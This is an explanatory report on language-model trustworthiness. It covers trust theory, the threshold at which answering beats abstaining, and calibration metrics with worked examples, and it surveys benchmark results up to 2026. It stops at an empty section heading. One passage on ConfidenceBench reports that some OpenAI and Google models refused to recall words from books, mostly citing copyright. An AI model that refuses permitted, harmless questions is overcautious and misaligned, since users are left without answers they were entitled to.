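# Trustworthy and useful language models: reliability, calibration and user trust

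## What makes a language model trustworthy, and what makes it useful?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them for answers, summaries, translations, software and advice. Their prose is fluent whether or not the content is right. A model is trustworthy for a stated task if people would be right to rely on it, whether or not they do. It is useful if its output is worth something to the person who asked. The two usually go together, because people usually want a correct answer, but they conflict when the model is unsure. An assistant that declined every difficult question would make few errors but would also be little help.

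*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people around the world, whose most common concern about AI was false or inaccurate output and the work of checking it. Researchers call a model's plausible but false or unsupported statements hallucinations. Examples in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) include legal briefs citing precedents that do not exist and an invented reduced fare for bereaved passengers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chat models what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained, meaning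 declined to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know".

### From classifiers to chat models

Language models are built with deep learning, in which programmers supply examples instead of rules. Data passes through many layers of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is called its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output differs from the target. Most current language models arrange these layers in a design called the transformer, whose attention mechanism calculates how relevant the other words in a passage are to the one being processed.

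In the mid-2010s, a team that wanted software to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable would collect labelled reviews and train a model for that job alone. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of the field, dates the break with this practice to between 2017 and 2019. Researchers began to train one large network on unlabelled text and then adapt it to each task, a step they call fine-tuning. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Processing via Large Pre-Trained Language Models* (2021) recounts that, for classification, they added extra layers on top of the language model and trained those along with the rest. Google's BERT, from 2018, is the best-known model of this type. Its fine-tuned versions still mostly chose from a fixed list of labels. A classifier assigns a probability to every label, so the probability of the label it picks can serve directly as its confidence,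 an estimate between 0 and 1 of its chance of being right.

OpenAI's GPT models generate text instead of choosing from a list of labels. A user can describe the task in a prompt, sometimes without training the model further. The model still computes probabilities, but they are for the next token (a word or part of one), and a correct answer can be worded in many ways. For example, "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are different strings with different probabilities. The output therefore doesn't clearly give the probability that the answer is true, and many researchers who study confidence have since tried to recover it.

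Developers now build a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the second stage, describes the base model's limitation, which is that it continues the user's text instead of answering it. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since questions often come in lists.

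Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate good responses to instructions. Preference tuning comes next. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then adjust the language model to score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original state. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT in 2022, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people preferred the result to much larger base models on instruction-following tasks. ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. A newer kind of post-training rewards the model when a program can confirm the outcome, such as a matching answer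 in mathematics or code that passes its tests. Only this last signal tests correctness directly, and it works only for tasks a program can check.

Two later developments matter for reliability. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and agents take actions, such as editing files or making purchases, where a person may have no chance to catch an error first. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. How reliable a system seems to a user depends on all of these parts.

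### Trust and trustworthiness

Research on trust in machines predates language models. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed decades of work on automation such as autopilots and factory controllers. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They distinguished this from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. Lee and See also report that the most widely used definition, from management research in 1995, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. From here on, user trust has a meaning close to that one, a person's willingness to rely on a system when its errors could harm them.

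*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) applies these ideas to AI and sets two conditions for trust. The first is that the user must have something to lose. For example, when a loan officer consults an AI credit score, trust is involved only if the officer sees a default as undesirable and knows the score might be wrong. An experiment that only asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task therefore measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

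The other demand is an explicit contract, meaning a statement of what the user trusts the model to do. Jacovi and colleagues show that correctness is a less simple contract than it sounds. A model might be right on 50% of yes-or-no cases, no better than chance, until an explanation reveals that it is usually right on one kind of case and usually wrong on another. Its accuracy is unchanged, but a user can now sensibly trust it on the first kind. The user needed a way to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The same paper mentions in passing that calibrated probabilities can also provide this, which is much of the reason to measure confidence.

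Specifying a contract makes it possible to distinguish trustworthiness from trust. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, even if nobody ever uses the model. Trust is a property of the user, so it can exist without trustworthiness, and vice versa.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when it results from trustworthiness. They define this by an imaginary intervention in which the model becomes worse at keeping its contract and nothing else changes. If the user's trust would fall, it is warranted. Suppose someone trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. Attractive interfaces and good models tend to occur together, since both cost money, but making the predictions worse would leave the interface, and therefore the trust, unchanged. This trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be excellent. A language model's fluent, assured prose may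 well affect trust in the same way as the interface. Bengio and colleagues list users' readiness to accept confident-sounding output among the reasons why AI failures raise concerns that human error does not.

The test is hard to apply in practice because, as Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge, we can't tell whether trust is warranted just by finding out whether a person trusts a model. They also describe the experimental work on the distinction as underdeveloped. They suggest that warranted trust can come from two sources. A user may follow the model's actual reasoning and find that it matches sound reasoning on the subject, much as a patient is reassured by a doctor who cites respectable studies. Or the user may rely on the model's results, like a patient who knows the doctor's record of correct diagnoses. This second kind of trust is really trust in the evaluation, and it is warranted only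 to the extent that the test cases resemble the cases still to come. For someone asking a chat assistant a question outside their own field, the track record is probably the more realistic basis for trust.

Mismatches between trust and trustworthiness cause harm in both directions. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation failed. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their opposite case is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. The literature calls the first error misuse and the second disuse. The aim is appropriate reliance, which for a language model means accepting its answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Distrust therefore has its place: if a model cannot keep a contract, a user who refuses to depend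 on it has judged well. (Lee and See use the word "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a machine's capability. In machine learning the word refers to the model's confidence, and that is its meaning from here on.)

Correctness is only one of many requirements for a trustworthy language model. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group published seven requirements for trustworthy AI: privacy, fairness, transparency, accountability, human oversight, robustness and the well-being of society. Belosevic (2025), in *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions*, applies them to language models. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) compares this list with others, including seven characteristics from the US standards agency NIST and eight dimensions from a benchmark called TrustLLM. Murthy and Sanneman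 (2025), in *LLMs Need to Go Beyond Computational Confidence Metrics to Establish Trust*, object that confidence scores address only one dimension of trust. The objection is reasonable, since a model could report its confidence perfectly and still leak medical records. The rest of this report covers reliability, calibration and user trust, which are only part of trustworthiness but matter in nearly every use.

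### Accuracy, reliability and calibration

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A model that answers 740 of 1,000 questions correctly has an accuracy of 74%.

Reliability means performing a task correctly and consistently across repeated runs, rewordings and changed conditions. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". Average accuracy can hide such failures. For example, two agents could both score 80%, one by always succeeding on the same four-fifths of its tasks and the other by having an 80% chance of success on every attempt at any task. A company can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but it can't know in advance when the second will fail.

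Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that gives 100 answers with 80% confidence is well calibrated at that level if 80 of them are right, and overconfident if only 55 are.

Definitions of reliability vary. Bengio and colleagues define it broadly, as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, ask for accurate, consistent and robust performance, which is close to the definition above. Rabanser and colleagues count calibration as a component of reliability, on the engineering principle that a system should fail predictably. That is reasonable, but some cases are easier to describe if the two are kept separate. For example, a model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but few people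 would call it reliable.

### When an answer is worth giving

A model's usefulness is its value to the user, which depends on what it is used for. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for an elevator. They also note that OpenAI's guidance only ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking isn't enough to decide whether a doubtful answer is worth giving, which requires assigning each outcome a numerical value.

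Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer cost L points, so that L expresses how bad an error is compared with how good a correct answer is. If an answer has probability p of being right, then

expected score of answering = p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

Abstaining scores 0. Answering is therefore the better choice when p(1 + L) is greater than L, that is, when

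p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. When there is no penalty for errors, the threshold is zero and a model should always guess. It rises to 50% at L = 1, to 75% at L = 3 and to 90% at L = 9. A threshold t corresponds to a penalty of t/(1 − t). (An earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects this to 3, which matches the formula.) Kalai and colleagues show that rewarding abstention leads to the same decisions as penalizing errors. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident, as with L = 3.

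A model given no such rule still behaves as if it had one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence fell to about 38.6%. In the formula, that threshold corresponds to a penalty of about 0.63 of a point for a wrong answer, which is less than the reward for a right one. This may be suitable for a pub quiz, but the threshold would be too low for questions about drug doses.

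An example shows how much depends on L. Suppose a model would answer 600 questions with 90% accuracy and another 400 with 50% accuracy. If it answers all of them, it gets 540 + 200 = 740 right and 60 + 200 = 260 wrong. If it answers only the first 600 and abstains on the other 400, it gets 540 right and 60 wrong.

| Cost of an error (L) | Answering threshold | Score, answering everything | Score, answering only the first group |
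|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 740 | 540 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 610 | 510 |
| 1 | 50% | 480 | 480 |
| 3 | 75% | −40 | 360 |

At L = 3, the 260 errors lose 780 points, more than all the right answers earn, so the user would have done better with no model at all. Restricting the same model to the questions it handles well turns the loss into a gain of 360 points. At L = 0.5, the same restriction lowers the score, because each doubtful answer is worth a quarter of a point on average and 400 abstentions therefore lose 100 points. The model and its accuracy are the same in every row, and only the penalty for an error changes. That penalty depends on the user's situation, so no single level of caution can suit everybody.

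The scoring omits the harm that abstaining usually does to the user, who loses time or asks a worse source. If the scoring deducts *a* points for abstaining, the same algebra lowers the threshold for answering to (*L* − *a*)/(1 + *L*). At *L* = 3, a half-point deduction lowers it from 75% to 62.5%.

This also assumes that the model's confidence carries information about which answers are likely to be correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which derives an equivalent rule, cautions that the rule supplies an incentive but does not ensure that a model knows its true chance of success. Suppose the model in the example reports 90% confidence on every question. At L = 3 every answer clears the threshold, so it answers all 1,000 questions and scores −40. Its confidence is the same for both groups of questions, so it cannot answer one group and abstain on the other. Correcting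 its average overconfidence would not fix this. If it reported 74% every time, its confidence would match its overall accuracy, but every question would fall just short of the threshold. The model would abstain on all 1,000 and score 0, when 360 points were available.

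## How is calibration measured, and how do current models score?

To test a model's calibration, researchers need questions with known answers, the model's answers and a confidence for each one. Some take the confidence from the probabilities the model computes for its text. Others prompt the model for a number, called verbalized confidence. With either method, researchers need a large group of answers to judge whether the confidence was justified. If a model gives 80% confidence to an answer that turns out to be wrong, 80% may still have been the correct figure, because one in five such answers should be wrong.

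### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence p,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p.

No finite test can check this condition directly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and very few answers will share the same value. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins by confidence, for example ten bins of equal width, and calculate the accuracy and average confidence in each. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. For a perfectly calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap between a point and the diagonal may come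 from only three answers out of a thousand.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, in which each bin counts in proportion to its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n is the number of answers and n_b the number in bin b. Zero is the best possible value.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 0.9 confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 0.6 confidence, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the 0.9 group is 75%, a gap of 0.15. Accuracy in the 0.6 group is 60%, so there is no gap. The ECE weights each gap by the group's share of the answers, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

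### The Brier score and AUROC

Glenn Brier proposed another measure in 1950, for weather forecasts. The Brier score needs no bins. It compares each confidence c with the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages the squared differences:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (c_i − y_i)².

A lower score is better. In the example, each right answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 0.45 + 12.15 + 3.84 + 5.76 = 22.2, which divided by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.222. More than half of that comes from the 15 wrong answers at 0.9.

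The squaring matters. Suppose an answer has a true probability q of being right and the model states c. Its expected score is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on c, and the term before it is smallest when c = q. A model therefore gets its best expected score by stating the true probability, which makes the score a proper scoring rule. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome is not a proper scoring rule, because a model can improve its expected score by overstating its confidence. For an answer with a 75% chance of being right, the expected difference is 0.375 if the model states 0.75 but only 0.25 if it states 1.

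AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures whether right answers tend to carry higher confidence than wrong ones. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) computes it by moving a threshold from high to low confidence, plotting the share of right answers above the threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, and taking the area under the curve. The result equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

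AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong).

An AUROC of 1 means that confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 means it doesn't separate them at all. The example has 69 right answers and 31 wrong ones, which make 2,139 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 pairs, and another 1,059 are ties, which each count as half. The AUROC is (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or 0.58.

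The table compares this model with two others that give the same 100 answers. One always gives its overall accuracy, 0.69, as its confidence. The other is the original model with each confidence of 0.9 corrected to 0.75.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 60 answers, 0.6 on 40 | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 on all 100 answers | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 on 60 answers, 0.6 on 40 | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |

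The constant model has a perfect ECE and a better Brier score than the original, although its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains this by splitting the score into two parts, which is possible for any strictly proper score, such as the Brier score. The calibration part measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, and the refinement part is lower when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The calibration and refinement parts are 0.0135 and 0.2085 for the original model, and 0 and 0.2139 for the constant model. The original model's better refinement is therefore outweighed by its overconfidence. The correction removes the overconfidence while preserving the refinement.

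A model with constant confidence, like the earlier one that always reported 74%, cannot answer the questions it is more likely to get right and abstain on the rest. An overconfident model answers questions on which it should abstain. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4, the answering threshold is 80%. The original model still answers the 60 questions on which it claims 90% confidence, gets 45 right and 15 wrong, and scores 45 − 60 = −15. The corrected model abstains on every question and scores 0. Users need confidence that is both calibrated and informative, so a report that gives only the ECE, which measures calibration, is incomplete.

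### Weaknesses of the scores

ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins. If a model gives 50 answers at 0.82 confidence and gets 46 right, then gives 50 at 0.88 and gets 39 right, it is underconfident by 0.10 in the first group and overconfident by 0.10 in the second. With ten bins, all the answers fall between 0.8 and 0.9, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the groups separate and the ECE is 0.10. Bins that are too narrow inflate the ECE instead. If every bin held a single answer, a perfectly calibrated model with confidences all close to 0.7 would have a gap of about 0.3 on each right answer and 0.7 on each wrong one, for an ECE of about 0.42.

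*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) chooses the bins less arbitrarily with a method called ECESweep, which uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. No method solves the problem completely. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that nobody can reliably estimate the squared version of the error from a finite sample without further assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends the calibration part of the Brier score as a bin-free alternative, but that part is the same squared error, so the same limit applies. It was easy to compute in the example above only because the model used two confidence values. The complete Brier score avoids the difficulty, but it mixes calibration with everything else it measures.

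A model can also get a low ECE because the test is easy, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out. A model that is right 97% of the time and always claims 99% confidence has an ECE of 0.02, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 3% of answers that are wrong.

Conversely, a model with a low average calibration error can still be badly calibrated in some probability ranges. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also report the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to decide whether two shop listings describe the same product. Its ECE was 0.019, but the gap in the worst bin averaged 0.93. That gap may reflect only a handful of pairs,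 because the model gave nearly every pair a probability close to 0 or 1 and the researchers spread 1,916 pairs over about 44 bins. The maximum is especially sensitive to bins that contain little data.

An average score can also hide poor calibration for particular groups of people or subjects. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on every question and is right on 95% of questions in one language and 65% in another. If the test has equal numbers of questions in each language, the ECE is 0, even though the model is overconfident in the second. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of medical pulse signals, notes that every calibration measure based on averages has this defect. Computing the score separately for each group avoids it. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) did so for two language models, Llama 3 and Aya, on a multilingual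 exam. Both were much worse calibrated in other languages than in English, regardless of the number of bins. With ten or more bins, the ECE outside English was about 23% for Llama 3 and 27% to 28% for Aya.

In the same study, ECE and Brier score gave conflicting results for Llama 3 in Chinese. Its ECE was its worst in any language, about 42%, but its Brier score was almost its best outside English. The model was mostly wrong in Chinese and reported fairly low confidence. That confidence was still far above its accuracy, so its ECE was high, but low confidence in wrong answers keeps the squared differences in the Brier score small. Brier scores are therefore hard to compare between tests on which a model's accuracy differs greatly.

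#### Changes in wording

All of these scores use one wording of each question and answer, and a different wording can change the model's confidence. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a model had to choose a word to describe a character who practises for months before taking a driving test. The model gave the correct answer, "devoted", a probability of 0.04. When the researchers replaced it with "dedicated", which means almost the same thing, the probability rose to 0.94.

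Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested how common such instability is. They applied ten methods of estimating confidence to 11 language models and four sets of factual questions. Confidence should stay the same when only the wording of the instructions or answer changes, and it should change when the answer's meaning does. Most methods passed the tests in which only the wording changed. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of a method's confidence across ten versions of the instructions was typically between 0.01 and 0.11. These versions differed only slightly (for example, "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question"), and the question itself stayed fixed, so the result is weak evidence of how confidence behaves when users phrase the question differently.

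The methods did much worse when the meaning of the answer changed. Many gave nearly the same confidence to two answers that contradicted each other. A simulation in the same paper shows why the usual scores don't detect this. The researchers gave each simulated question a difficulty, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and made each answer right with a probability of one minus the difficulty. An estimator that used only the difficulty, and not the answer, still scored respectably, with an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such an estimator can show a user which questions are risky, but it cannot help anyone choose between two answers to the same question or detect a wrong answer to a question the model normally gets right.

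#### One answer or many

A related ambiguity concerns what the confidence is about. Chat models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question may produce a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish the correctness of one response from the model's capability on the question, by which they mean the share of runs on which it would succeed. Let μ stand for that share and s for the confidence. Averaged over many runs, the ordinary Brier score for one question is

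(s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

The squared difference (s − μ)² is the error in judging capability, and μ(1 − μ) comes only from the randomness of the output. A model that solves a problem on 70% of runs and reports 0.7 has judged its capability perfectly, but its average Brier score is still 0.21. Someone who inspects a particular response could score better by reporting a confidence near 1 when it is right and near 0 when it is wrong.

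Yang and colleagues measured capability by running three open models 100 times on each question. Questions that a model got wrong in a single sampled response had success rates ranging from 0 to 1, so one run is a poor guide to capability. The researchers also asked each model to estimate its chance of success before answering. The estimates from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored better than random numbers on all seven question sets. Those from Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, scored worse than random numbers on three sets, including one of obscure factual questions, where they scored 0.467 and the random numbers scored 0.311 (lower is better).

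Published calibration scores usually apply to single responses. This suits a patient who reads one reply about a drug and needs to know whether it is right. But even a perfectly accurate score may mislead a company that needs to know a model's success rate, either to choose between two models for a certain kind of request or to decide how many attempts to pay for.

### Findings from 2017 to 2022

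Current interest in calibration largely dates from work by Guo and colleagues, who found that neural networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated. On a standard set of small photographs, a five-layer network of a 1998 design had an ECE of 4.9%, while a more accurate modern network with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.5%. Text classifiers were also miscalibrated, with ECEs of 8.0% on sorting news articles into 20 categories and 6.6% on judging film reviews, though only 0.9% on an easier news collection. Temperature scaling, a correction with a single adjustable number, reduced the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.3%.

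Language models with general pretraining did better, at least on familiar material. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on similar data and on data from a different source. The ECE was between 1.8% and 2.7% on similar data and between 3.6% and 12.6% on data from a different source. RoBERTa's accuracy fell most on the task of choosing the most likely continuation of a scene, from 82% to 42% on a deliberately difficult version, and its ECE rose from 1.8% to 11.9%. Its confidence fell less than its accuracy did, and the newest tests show the same problem in chat models.

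Jiang and colleagues measured calibration in models that generate text. UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 trained to answer questions, was right on 44% of a hard set of multiple-choice questions and had an ECE of 0.22. A larger version was right on 48%, with an ECE of 0.175. (They binned every answer option, not only the chosen one, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for classifiers.) The larger model was better calibrated, the reverse of the trend in image networks. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) confirmed this for multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and improved further with a few examples in the prompt. The format of the question also mattered a good deal, so this result applies to a particular way of asking.

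### Tests of chat models in 2026

Most people now use chat models, which they can ask directly how confident they are in an answer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025 in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which limits researchers' freedom to pick the analysis that gives the most appealing result. The six question sets included true-or-false trivia, school science, SAT reading comprehension and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

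That average combines errors in opposite directions. On the science questions, OpenAI's o3 was right 98% of the time but reported only 83% confidence. On the law school puzzles, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time but reported 86% confidence. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people, who tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, as it would in a model that reported 75% confidence on every question. The overall figure of nine points of overconfidence therefore depends on how many hard questions the test contained, and an easier mix could have made the same models look underconfident.

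The question sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built another, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty varies. The model learns the sex of an American and an age that the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the correct probability. For a guess g and a margin r, it is

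Σ S_i × q_i, summed over every age i from g − r to g + r,

where S_i is the chance that the person survives to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Unlike most tests, this one compares confidence with a known probability and not with a single right or wrong outcome.

The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average. Ten of the 11 models achieved between 53.0% and 54.5%, so they guessed almost equally well and differed mainly in their confidence. The models' average reported confidence was 34.2% with a margin of one year, when the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% with a margin of 20 years, when the true probability was 92.0%. The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. The worst model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3, reported about 80% confidence on average, and this hardly changed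 with the difficulty of the question.

The life tables are public, so models may have memorised them. The researchers had another model check the stated reasoning for signs of memorisation, and it found strong evidence in 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. Memorisation could explain part of these models' advantage, but not all of it, because Claude Sonnet 3.7, another reasoning model, showed such signs in only one of 751 answers and still had an ECE of 0.040. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers removed every suspect answer.

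Reasoning models were not always well calibrated on the other sets. In one set, the models rated answers that the researchers supplied, about half of them deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4, also a reasoning model, gave these answers an average confidence of 96%, although only 52% were true. The average for o3 was 54%. The prompt told each model that it had produced the answer itself, which may have discouraged some models from doubting it.

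#### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they keep private, so that developers cannot train on them. There are 50 questions of each of four kinds. Some require the model to imagine a physical scene, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Others ask for precise calculation, or for a particular word from a well-known book. The last kind is practically unknowable, for example the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100. A volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

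The main measure is the Brier score. The last column below shows the score each model would have received if it had reported its overall accuracy as its confidence every time, like the constant model in the worked example. This score depends only on the model's accuracy.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
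| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated, a title they give to Claude Opus 4.6. On the Brier score this is a tie, because the two differ only beyond the third decimal and their scores varied by more than that between runs. By ECE, GPT-5 Standard is slightly ahead of both. The last column supports the claim better. Opus 4.6 improves on constant confidence by 0.079 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.040, so Opus reached the same score with fewer right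 answers and more informative confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro make the point more clearly still. Their accuracy is almost identical, but the Gemini model's ECE is twice as high and its confidence was worth no more than a constant.

Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random among the four options and always reports 25% confidence. The comparison is a little unfair, because a guesser who is nearly always wrong and reports low confidence easily gets a low (good) score, as Llama 3 did in Chinese. A fairer comparison is with the score a model would have had if it had reported the same confidence for every answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models tested, failed by this standard too, scoring 0.367 when constant confidence would have given it 0.247. Most of its answers carried either about 25% confidence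 or more than 80%, with little relation to whether they were right.

Other developers' newer models did improve. The Brier score of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell from 0.251 for version 4 to 0.183 for version 4.5 and 0.145 for version 4.6. Accuracy dropped slightly between versions 4.5 and 4.6, so that improvement must have come from the model's confidence estimates. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. Larger models generally beat smaller ones from the same generation, although GPT-5 at low effort scored worse than the smaller GPT-5 Mini and Nano.

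The volunteer's confidence was the most informative, with the lowest ECE and the largest improvement over a constant. But there was only one volunteer, and 200 questions written by one author are a narrow test. The questions also suit some models better than others. Several OpenAI and Google models refused to recall words from books, mostly on copyright grounds, and the researchers scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, which is penalized less than a confident mistake.

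#### Results from September 2026

Two later studies include newer or smaller models, though developers have since released stronger ones. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports verbalized confidence on three tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had ECEs of 0.117, 0.314 and 0.391. Its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had lower ECEs of 0.076, 0.222 and 0.159, though the last two are still large. On the last test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ECE of only 0.075, but its AUROC was 0.670, against 0.748 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Claude model would therefore be better for someone who wants to take the stated percentages at face value, and Gemini 3.5 Flash for someone who only wants to pick out the least certain answers for a person to check.

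*When Words Fall Short* reports worse scores for two small commercial models. GPT-5 Mini had a Brier score of 0.306 and an AUROC of 0.603, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.279 and 0.671. Both would have had a better Brier score, 0.25, if they had reported 50% confidence for every answer. Yet on ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.131, better than several larger models. The two tests used different questions, and a model's calibration score depends on the questions and how the model is asked. People who plan to act on a model's confidence need to measure its calibration on questions like their own.

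## Why do language models guess instead of admitting doubt?

Kalai and colleagues, who collected the three invented meanings of "PGGB", attribute such guesses to both stages of training. Pretraining produces a model that makes some errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. Post-training could teach the model to abstain instead, but developers judge the result with tests on which a guess scores better than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues support the claim about pretraining with a theorem, but their claim about tests is an argument about incentives, and the evidence for it is more mixed.

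### Errors that begin in pretraining

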